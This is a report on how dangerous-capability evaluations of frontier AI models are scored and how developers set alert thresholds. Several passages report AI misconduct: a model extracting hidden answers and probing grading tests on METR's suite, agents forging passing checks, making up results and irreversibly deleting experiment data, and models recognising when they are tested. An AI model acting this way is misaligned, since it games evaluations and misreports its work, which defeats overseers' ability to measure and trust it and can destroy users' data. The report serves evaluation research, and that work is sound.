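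A component test, which measures a single skill, stops being useful as a warning once models score close to 100%, because it can no longer show much improvement. On Irregular's component tests of simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Irregular found larger differences between the two models in its other tests, where Astra also solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

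AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. The score on a precursor test built from only a few tasks could therefore fall even while models were getting closer to the dangerous capability.

The same difficulties apply to self-replication, in which an AI system would copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. AISI built the RepliBench benchmark to detect the first signs of this ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks simplified self-replication tasks separately from precursor skills, the more general abilities a system would need first. It reports that the success rate on software tasks that take a person about an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by late 2025.

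That is a large gain in a skill that self-replication would probably require, but it does not show how often a model could complete the whole process. A system that can write the necessary software may still be unable to obtain computing power or keep a copy running. To find out whether the component scores predict success, evaluators would have to compare them with results on the complete task, as Apollo Research did for scheming.

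## What graded scores gain and lose against pass/fail tests

A pass/fail test of self-replication would directly measure how often a model completes the whole process, which scores on component skills cannot do. But it would record only zeros until a model succeeded.

Pass/fail tests have the advantage of measuring the outcome people fear, such as an agent taking over a network, whether or not the agent followed the evaluator's 32 steps. They also give full credit to an agent that takes a route missing from a fixed list of stages, or that recovers from its mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks, and had people mark the first wrong step in each. In 343 runs, about 30% of the successful ones, the agent made a mistake but still solved the task.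 A score that deducted marks for errors would have underrated all of these runs.

Graded scores are useful because they provide information even when every run fails. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, dropped pure pass/fail scoring for this reason.

Graded scores also show where agents stop, but not why. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, diagnosed 122 genuine failures by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. In 36 of them, the agent's main fault was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". An agent stuck like this would have the same stage count as one that lacked the skill for the next stage, even though a better scaffold might get the stuck agent further.

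### Ten runs of two failing models

The two agents described earlier pass each of 32 stages with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90. If each makes ten runs, the chance that neither completes the task even once is 0.99 × 0.71, or about 70%.

Their average stage counts, 4.0 and 8.7, differ by 4.7. With the standard deviations given earlier for single runs, the standard error of the difference is

√[(4.5² + 8.4²)/10] ≈ 3.0

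Graded scoring helps, but with ten runs the expected difference is still only about 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they call a difference real. The weaker agent would come out ahead in roughly one test in 20.

Stage results are more informative if the evaluator is testing one model and already knows its reliability is either 0.80 or 0.90. Each stage the model passes multiplies the odds in favour of 0.90 by 0.9/0.8, and each stage it fails halves them. A typical result for the stronger agent, 87 passes and ten failures, multiplies the odds by about 28. Ten failed whole runs divide them by 1.4, wrongly favouring 0.80. However, an evaluator rarely knows this much beforehand.

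How much graded scoring helps also depends on how good the models are. The table shows roughly how many runs per model an evaluator needs to detect a difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Reliability per stage | End-to-end success rates | Runs needed, pass/fail | Runs needed, average stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.08% and 3.4% | 240 | 32 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 3.4% and 19% | 59 | 35 |
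| 0.96 and 0.98 | 27% and 52% | 55 | 60 |

When success is rare, the graded score needs about a seventh as many runs as a pass/fail test. Once both models often finish, it has no advantage, partly because no run can score above 32. These numbers are based on equally hard stages.

### What counts as a pass

A pass/fail test also depends on human judgment. It avoids the stages and weights that a graded score needs, but someone still has to decide what counts as a pass, and this decision can change the result enormously.

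In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR scored each software task as a success or a failure, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

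| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. A few long tasks strongly influence the estimate. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks.

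How to score cheating depends on the danger being measured. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can write the software, so 270 hours would be a poor measure of its programming ability. But if the evaluator wants to know whether a model can get around restrictions, the cheating is evidence that it can, and counting it as an ordinary failure hides that evidence. Graded scores have the same problem, because an agent can also cheat to pass a stage.

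Rahman and colleagues found a different problem in runs that had passed. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. In another, the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Agents also wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

Across all the runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Depending on which of two AI judges assessed them, 3 or 14 of the solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action. That is at most about 1% of the solved runs, too few to undermine success rates in general. It matters more for a dangerous-capability test, where a single pass may set off a costly response, so someone should read the record of that run before anyone acts on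 the result. A keyword search would not be enough, since it missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

Rahman and colleagues had six AI models read the records of programming and computer-use runs. None could identify the first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs, but they were much better at judging whether a run had gone wrong at all. A graded score that relies on an AI judge to find where the agent went wrong may therefore be less trustworthy than the same judge's verdict on whether the run failed.

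Recorded failures can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs recorded as failures on five public benchmarks and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were mistaken. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the automatic check rejected its solution. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were false.

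If the 16 rejected solutions are typical, an agent that scores 20% on a benchmark may really succeed 29% of the time. The error is probably smaller on tasks that agents hardly ever complete, because there are fewer correct solutions to reject. But if the check always rejects the only route an agent has found, the agent will score zero however often it succeeds.

### Full completion and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

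OSWorld 2.0 shows how much the two kinds of score can differ on the same runs. It has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Each task has an average of 27 checks, which examine the final state of the computer, so an agent can do the work in any order.

Every task gets a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a self-improving agent on part of the benchmark, defines the two totals for N tasks as

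partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N

full-completion score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1)/N

An agent's partial score is always at least as high as its full-completion score. An agent that completes half of every task has a partial score of 50% and a full-completion score of zero, while one that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50% on both.

The table gives the results for the strongest models. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average credit the models earned on tasks they did not finish.

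| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |

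Four of the rows have partial scores within 0.6 points of each other, but their full-completion scores range from 13.0% to 18.5%. With several actions per step, GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit but five points lower on finished tasks. That gap is only about six tasks, so another set of runs could close it. Even so, readers can't tell from a partial score of 49% how many tasks a model finished.

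Partial and full-completion scores differ most on long tasks, which most resemble the attacks that early-warning evaluations are about. On tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, every model in the comparison scored zero on full completion, while partial scores stayed high.

*OSWorld 2.0* also concludes that extra computation raises partial credit instead of completion, but its main comparison only weakly supports this. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 5 points higher on partial credit but 8 points higher on completion. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of computation because it uses two different models.

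Confusing partial scores with completion rates could cause a false alarm. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who compared that with Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% would think Astra finishes three and a half times as many tasks. Opus 4.8's partial score is 54.8%, so Astra's is about 18 points higher, and the increase in finished tasks is unknown.

Two scores of the same kind may not be comparable either. RSIAgent used 82 of the 108 tasks, from a later release of the benchmark, and scored one task as zero because its set-up had failed. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used all 108 tasks from the June release, but gave its agent a command line, which most of the official runs did not have. It also used the same configuration of a Qwen model to do the tasks, judge some of the results and play the user.

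### Cost, comparability and saturation

Graded tests take more work to build than pass/fail tests, which sometimes need only one check, such as whether the agent has retrieved a secret. OSWorld 2.0 needed over 2,900 checks. For each task, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring, two people completed the task, and several AI agents then attempted it. The designers used these attempts to look for ways to earn credit without doing the work, and for correct solutions that the checks would reject.

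But a graded test can be cheaper to run. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that price, running a task 32 times instead of 240 would save about $15,000 per model. The extra work of defining stages is therefore most worthwhile for expensive tasks that evaluators repeat on many models.

Pass/fail results are easier to compare over time than graded scores, because completing an unchanged task means the same thing for every model, while passing one stage of it may not. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, finding the hidden information predicted success much better for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Giving both models equal credit for that stage would have made the newer one look closer to success than it was.

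A change of scaffold can spoil either kind of comparison. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments with a scaffold that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. An evaluator who changed scaffolds between two models could mistake the scaffold's effect for progress.

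Both kinds of test eventually become too easy. A graded score shows differences between models earlier, while success is still rare, but high scores also bunch together near the top sooner. A model that finishes half its tasks and earns 90% of the credit on the others has a partial score of 95%, so later finishing every task would add only five points. On ExploitBench, OpenAI's newest model reached the ceiling about four months after the benchmark came out. METR's pass/fail suite has a similar limit, with too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

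Adding harder tasks solves this, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, adds tasks on a published schedule. Dong and colleagues recommend giving each combination of tasks, environments and checks its own version number, so that people can see when something has changed. To keep a trend line, evaluators also need to rerun some older models on the new version, which they can do only while developers still offer those models.

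### Training towards the stages

Developers have a good reason to train models on graded scores. If a model never completes a task, a reward given only for completion is always zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

Rahman and colleagues had to choose between a pass/fail and a graded reward when they trained a small model, Scout, to label each step of an agent's run as right or wrong. A reward for labelling every step correctly gave almost no signal, because one wrong label in a long run reduced it to zero. A graded reward that averaged Scout's accuracy on the right steps and on the wrong ones would have given 50% to a model that called every step right and caught no mistakes. They based the reward mainly on the product of the two accuracies, which is zero for that strategy.

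The stages of a dangerous-capability test could cause the same trouble. A model rewarded for each stage may learn to complete the easy stages and never finish the task. Its graded score would rise while its end-to-end success rate stayed at zero. An evaluator who expected it to progress from those stages to success, as earlier models had, would raise a false alarm.

Models can also learn to pass a check without doing what it is meant to measure. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route but checks only the points along the way, so a driving route would earn the credit. Pass/fail tests have this weakness too, but a graded test has many more checks to exploit. The best protection is to keep the stages and the records of test runs out of training. This is harder for a public benchmark, since its tasks and solutions may end up in training data by accident.

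### Partial credit and partial risk

Risk does not rise in proportion to the share of attack stages a model completes. In the 32-stage example, raising per-stage reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 increases the average share of stages passed from 12% to 27%, while the end-to-end success rate rises 43-fold. Someone who used the share of stages to measure risk would conclude that risk had roughly doubled. The score can also overstate an increase in risk, because it can climb from 30% to 90% while the model still fails every attack at the last stage.

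A failed run can also cause harm that has little to do with its score. An attacker who steals files early in an attack has done damage even if the rest fails, whereas a weapon that is 90% finished may not work at all. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that published a project's code along with a secret access key it had not noticed. Neither the share of stages passed nor the end-to-end success rate would measure that harm, so an evaluator needs separate checks for it.

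### Which test answers which question

| Question | Pass/fail test | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent complete the whole task? | Yes, if one genuine run succeeds; failures leave room for rare success | Not from the score alone |
| How often does it complete the task? | Measures this directly once successes are common enough to count | Only with assumptions about how the stages combine |
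| Which of two failing models has got further? | Cannot tell | Can tell, given enough runs |
| Where do runs stop? | Cannot tell | Shows the stage, but not the cause |
| Has the agent found an unexpected route? | Counts it if the final check accepts the result | May miss it if the stages assume a fixed route |
| Was the success honest and harmless? | Needs a separate review | Needs a separate review |

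Once an evaluator has defined the stages, reporting both the number of completed runs and the stage results takes almost no extra work, because both come from the same runs. A reader who saw only the stage results could mistake a high partial score for a working attack, and one who saw only a row of zeros for completed runs could wrongly take it as evidence that the model is far from succeeding. Where agents cheat, the evaluator should report the results both with cheating counted as failure and with it counted as success, as METR did, because the number a reader needs depends on which danger they are worried about.

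## Setting an alarm below the danger threshold

Before testing a model, a developer needs to choose the danger threshold, set an alert threshold below it, and decide how often to test and what it will do if the model crosses either threshold. If it waits until the results are in, people who want to release the model can influence the standard it has to meet.

### From a score to a decision

Developers usually define danger thresholds in words. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls them "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". No test measures that directly, so someone has to work out which test results would imply it. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past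 15 years. Specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of that phase AI could automate.

For biology, developers often compare the model with human experts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the reasoning in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level on key technical tasks, a developer can take this as evidence that an important obstacle remains. This assumes that help below expert level is not dangerous enough to matter.

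The alert threshold has to be low enough to allow for capability gains between tests. Google designs its alerts to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It runs that assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. The time between tests can therefore vary with the release schedule.

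A low alert can trigger closer tests, and a higher one can trigger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes automated comparisons with earlier models that take days, and closer tests of specific skills that take up to a couple of weeks. If these show that the model has the skills, developers may simulate much of the threat scenario or add safeguards as a precaution. Developers may also decide in advance that a certain jump in scores, or a certain period of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, however distant the danger threshold seems.

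### Missed warnings and false alarms

A missed warning occurs when a model passes the danger threshold without an earlier alert. The developer may then release the model without adequate safeguards, or protect the model's files so poorly that someone steals them, and no later safeguard can undo the theft. A false alarm is an alert that goes off when the capability is not close. It can delay a release, use up money and staff time, and lead people to take the next alert less seriously.

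The Frontier Model Forum says developers may prefer to test too many models, because missing a harmful capability costs more than extra testing. A simple calculation shows how far this preference should go. Let p be the probability that the model will reach the danger threshold before the next test, F the cost of responding when there was no need, and M the extra cost of failing to respond when there was. Responding is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

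p > F/(F + M)

If a missed warning does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should respond once the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the response is only two more weeks of testing, a false alarm does little harm, and the developer should respond at an even lower probability. Pausing a large training run costs far more, so the developer should have stronger evidence before doing it.

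Testing more often finds a crossing sooner but makes false alarms more likely. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, six tests a year have a 26% chance of producing at least one. An evaluator can confirm each alert with a second test, though this uses up some of the lead time.

### How much lead time an alert gives

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every D months and has just reached the alert level A. After t months it will be at A × 2^(t/D). It reaches the danger level L when 2^(t/D) equals L/A, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives t = D × log₂(L/A). The developer may have tested just before the measure crossed the alert, in which case it will not find out until a full testing interval T has passed. The lead time it can count on is therefore

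lead time = D × log₂(L/A) − T

AISI has published estimates of D for hacking. It measures the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months.

If the alert is set at a quarter of the danger level, the measure has to double twice to reach the danger level. This takes 16 months on the first estimate and 9.4 months on the second. The table subtracts a three-month testing interval and then six months to build safeguards, both chosen for illustration. The rows for 4.1 and 5.0 months use the lowest and highest values AISI got when it recalculated the February estimate leaving out one model at a time.

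| Doubling time (months) | Alert to danger level | Lead time with tests every 3 months | Left after 6 months of building safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 5.0 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 4.7 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 4.1 | 8.2 | 5.2 | −0.8 |

In the last row, the safeguards arrive about three weeks after the capability.

A developer can also work out the alert level from the time it needs. If B is the time needed to build safeguards, the ratio of the danger level to the alert level must be at least 2^((T + B)/D). If T + B is nine months, the alert can be as high as 46% of the danger level with a doubling time of 8 months, but only 27% with a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the February estimate of 4.7 months is right, a developer that set its alert at 46% in November 2025 and kept it there would finish its safeguards 3.7 months late.

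The formula assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in steps, with each new model. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of its trends, and it warns against treating the fitted curve as a prediction. If a model arrived seven months early on AISI's measure, as Mythos Preview did on Epoch AI's index, the 9.4 months would shrink to 2.4, which is less than the testing interval in the example. A large enough step would take a developer's models straight from below the alert to above the danger level.

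The margin also has to cover weak elicitation. If better prompts or a larger budget would double the measured level, the developer has already lost one doubling time of warning, or 4.7 months on AISI's later estimate. AISI keeps its token budget low so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates what the models can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for techniques that outsiders discover after release, or treating an assessment as valid only for a limited time.

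The measure must also be able to reach the danger level. The share of stages completed cannot keep doubling, because it stops at 100%, so the formula does not apply to it. Task length has no such limit in principle, but the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If a developer had set its danger level at eight hours, this test could have shown that Mythos Preview was probably past it, but not by how much.

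### How testing effort affects detection

The lead-time formula assumes that tests always detect a crossing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that can miss one. It places dangers on a single severity scale from 0 to 10. The sensitivity r(y) describes how readily tests detect that a model has reached severity y. The evaluator's estimate is the highest severity at which any test has detected a dangerous capability. Tests above the model's true level never detect one, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

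By the time the true level has risen to y, the probability that the tests have detected a crossing of the threshold y* is

1 − exp(−S)

where S is the sensitivity added up (integrated) from y* to y. If the sensitivity is a constant k, S is k(y − y*), and the evaluator's estimate soon settles at an average of about 1/k below the true level.

Bova and colleagues put the danger threshold at 5 and compare a weaker testing effort with one four times as sensitive. Their results match k = 0.5 for the weaker effort and k = 2 for the stronger one. In the second row of the table, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above severity 6, as it might if nobody had paid for harder tests. The delay is the average number of time steps before detection, and the model's severity rises by 1 per step.

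| Testing | Weaker effort: crossings missed | Weaker effort: delay | Stronger effort: crossings missed | Stronger effort: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 | Almost none | 0.5 |
| Little testing above severity 6 | 40% | 1.27 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |

The weaker effort has a shorter average delay in the second row only because the average excludes crossings it never detects. If the danger threshold itself lies in the range with little testing, both efforts miss more than 80% of crossings.

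In this model, tests above the danger threshold can only reveal a crossing after it has happened, so an early warning requires tests between the alert level and the danger threshold. For an alert at severity 3 and a danger threshold at 5, the same formula gives the weaker effort a 63% chance of raising the alert in time and the stronger effort a 98% chance.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the testing budget between tests near the level of current models and tests of more severe dangers. A developer that tests only slightly beyond current models will increasingly underestimate the danger. But if it tests only at the danger threshold, it will not see models approaching it, and may cut its spending on tests because nothing seems to be happening. The longer a developer delays, the more it must spend in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

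The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions probably do not hold in practice, and they found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published results. The model also leaves out false alarms, so it can't show when extra testing would do more harm than good.

### Alerts at Google

Google's reports give the clearest public examples of alert thresholds in use. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. Since April 2026, Google's framework has included "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant rather than severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological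 and nuclear weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached an alert in one of the four main areas that Google assessed.

| Area | Main evidence | Kind of evidence | Alert reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 hard skill challenges and none of 13 simulated attacks | Pass/fail, then expert review | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Answers accurate but seldom new or detailed enough to add much | Mostly expert judgment, plus multiple-choice scores | No |
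| AI research | Scores on research tasks relative to a human solution | Graded | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Changes in the beliefs and behaviour of study participants | Graded | No |

Each skill challenge tests one bottleneck, such as writing an attack on a known flaw. Earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of those through unintended shortcuts, but Google counted them because its specialists thought the model could probably have solved both as intended.

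Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The number of attempts can therefore affect whether a model reaches the alert threshold. A challenge that a model solves in 1% of attempts has a 10% chance of counting as solved after ten attempts, and an 87% chance after 200.

Google cited the 13 simulated attacks as confirmation that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level. The attacks were scored pass/fail and none succeeded, so the result did not show how close the model was to that level. Even zero successes in 200 attempts at one challenge would rule out only success rates above 1.5%. Google called the results preliminary and said it hoped to publish more detail later.

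Several models in a row have also set off the cyber alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro set it off too, still without reaching the critical level. These could be false alarms, or the alert could be giving a long lead time. Either way, an alert that every new model sets off no longer shows whether the danger is getting closer, so the developer needs a second alert at a higher threshold.

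Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's biological alert. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level for weapons, but later concluded that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on one set of biology questions yet did not reach the alert, because Google had since revised its framework to focus on real-world harm. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The new standard may well be better, but an outsider who saw only the two alert results would get the wrong idea about the trend.

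Google was less certain about Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out in its summary that the model had reached various thresholds. He adds that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, which makes low scores less reassuring. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* reports that Google first gave access only to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's hacking ability.

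### "Cannot rule out"

Google applies a safety margin when it judges whether a model has reached a critical level. If Google cannot rule out from the evidence that the model has reached that level, it labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards as though it had. A developer using this rule can respond before any run succeeds, instead of waiting for proof of the capability.

OpenAI made a similar statement about GPT-6 Astra. Its framework has a High level and a Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began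 releasing it to selected customers.

The August statement was a judgment about what the evidence could rule out. *Path to Astra* includes a pass/fail measure, Astra's success rate on the newer ExploitBench bugs.

The August statement came only 25 days before Astra's designation. An earlier warning came in February, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. That was about seven months before the designation, less than the nine months for testing and building safeguards in the earlier example. The High level has its own safeguards and is not simply an alert for Critical, but the gap shows how quickly a leading developer can move from one level to the next.

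Anthropic's policy shows that the planned response can change as well as the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes an earlier version that paired "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over competitors. An alert gives less protection if the response depends on the developer's lead at the time.

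A threshold stated in words also leaves room for interpretation. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, but to check this, an outsider would need to know how much help Anthropic thinks the threshold requires.

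### Margins set by judgment

Critics can fairly object that developers choose these margins by judgment and can change them when they become inconvenient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, and some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. The scores cover only what is written down, and developers may do more or less in practice.

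There is also little evidence that any particular margin works. In Apollo Research's back-test, many pairs of thresholds missed models that schemed, even though the researchers already had the results when they chose the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that one of the hardest parts of testing for key skills is deciding what level of performance makes a real difference to risk.

Waiting for a complete success before raising the alarm would give no advance warning. If the alert level equals the danger level, log₂(L/A) is zero and the lead time is −T. A developer that tests every three months could then learn of the capability three months after it arrived, and would still have to build the safeguards. Waiting would not remove the need for judgment either, because pass/fail tests also depend on it.

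The objection supports publishing the assumptions behind a margin more than it supports having no margin. Before testing its next model, a developer could state its danger level, alert level, assumed doubling time, testing interval and the time it needs for safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers register their test plans in advance, but that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A dated list of changes, with reasons, would let them fix such flaws openly. Outsiders could also check the margin whenever new evidence appeared. For example, when AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time, anyone could have used the published assumptions to calculate how far the developer should lower its alert level.
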